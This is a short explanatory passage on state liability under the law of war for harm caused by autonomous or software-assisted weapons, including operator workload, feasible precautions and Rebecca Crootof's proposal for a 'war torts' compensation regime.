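A state is responsible for violations of the law of war by its armed forces and must compensate for the resulting harm. Its responsibility generally does not depend on proof that any individual intended harm. If an army assigns 78 matches an hour to one operator when it could have sent fewer systems, it may have failed to take feasible precautions even if the operator did their best. The state cannot avoid responsibility by blaming the software, though it may have a separate claim against the software's supplier.

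State responsibility does not cover every death, because an attacker can take all feasible precautions and still hit a lorry. Rebecca Crootof's *War Torts* (2016) proposes that states also pay for serious harm from autonomous weapons when nobody has acted with criminal intent. This rule would give victims' families a remedy without requiring them to find a guilty officer, and give armies a financial reason to employ enough operators. But no treaty imposes it, and a state that denies carrying out a strike is unlikely to pay voluntarily.
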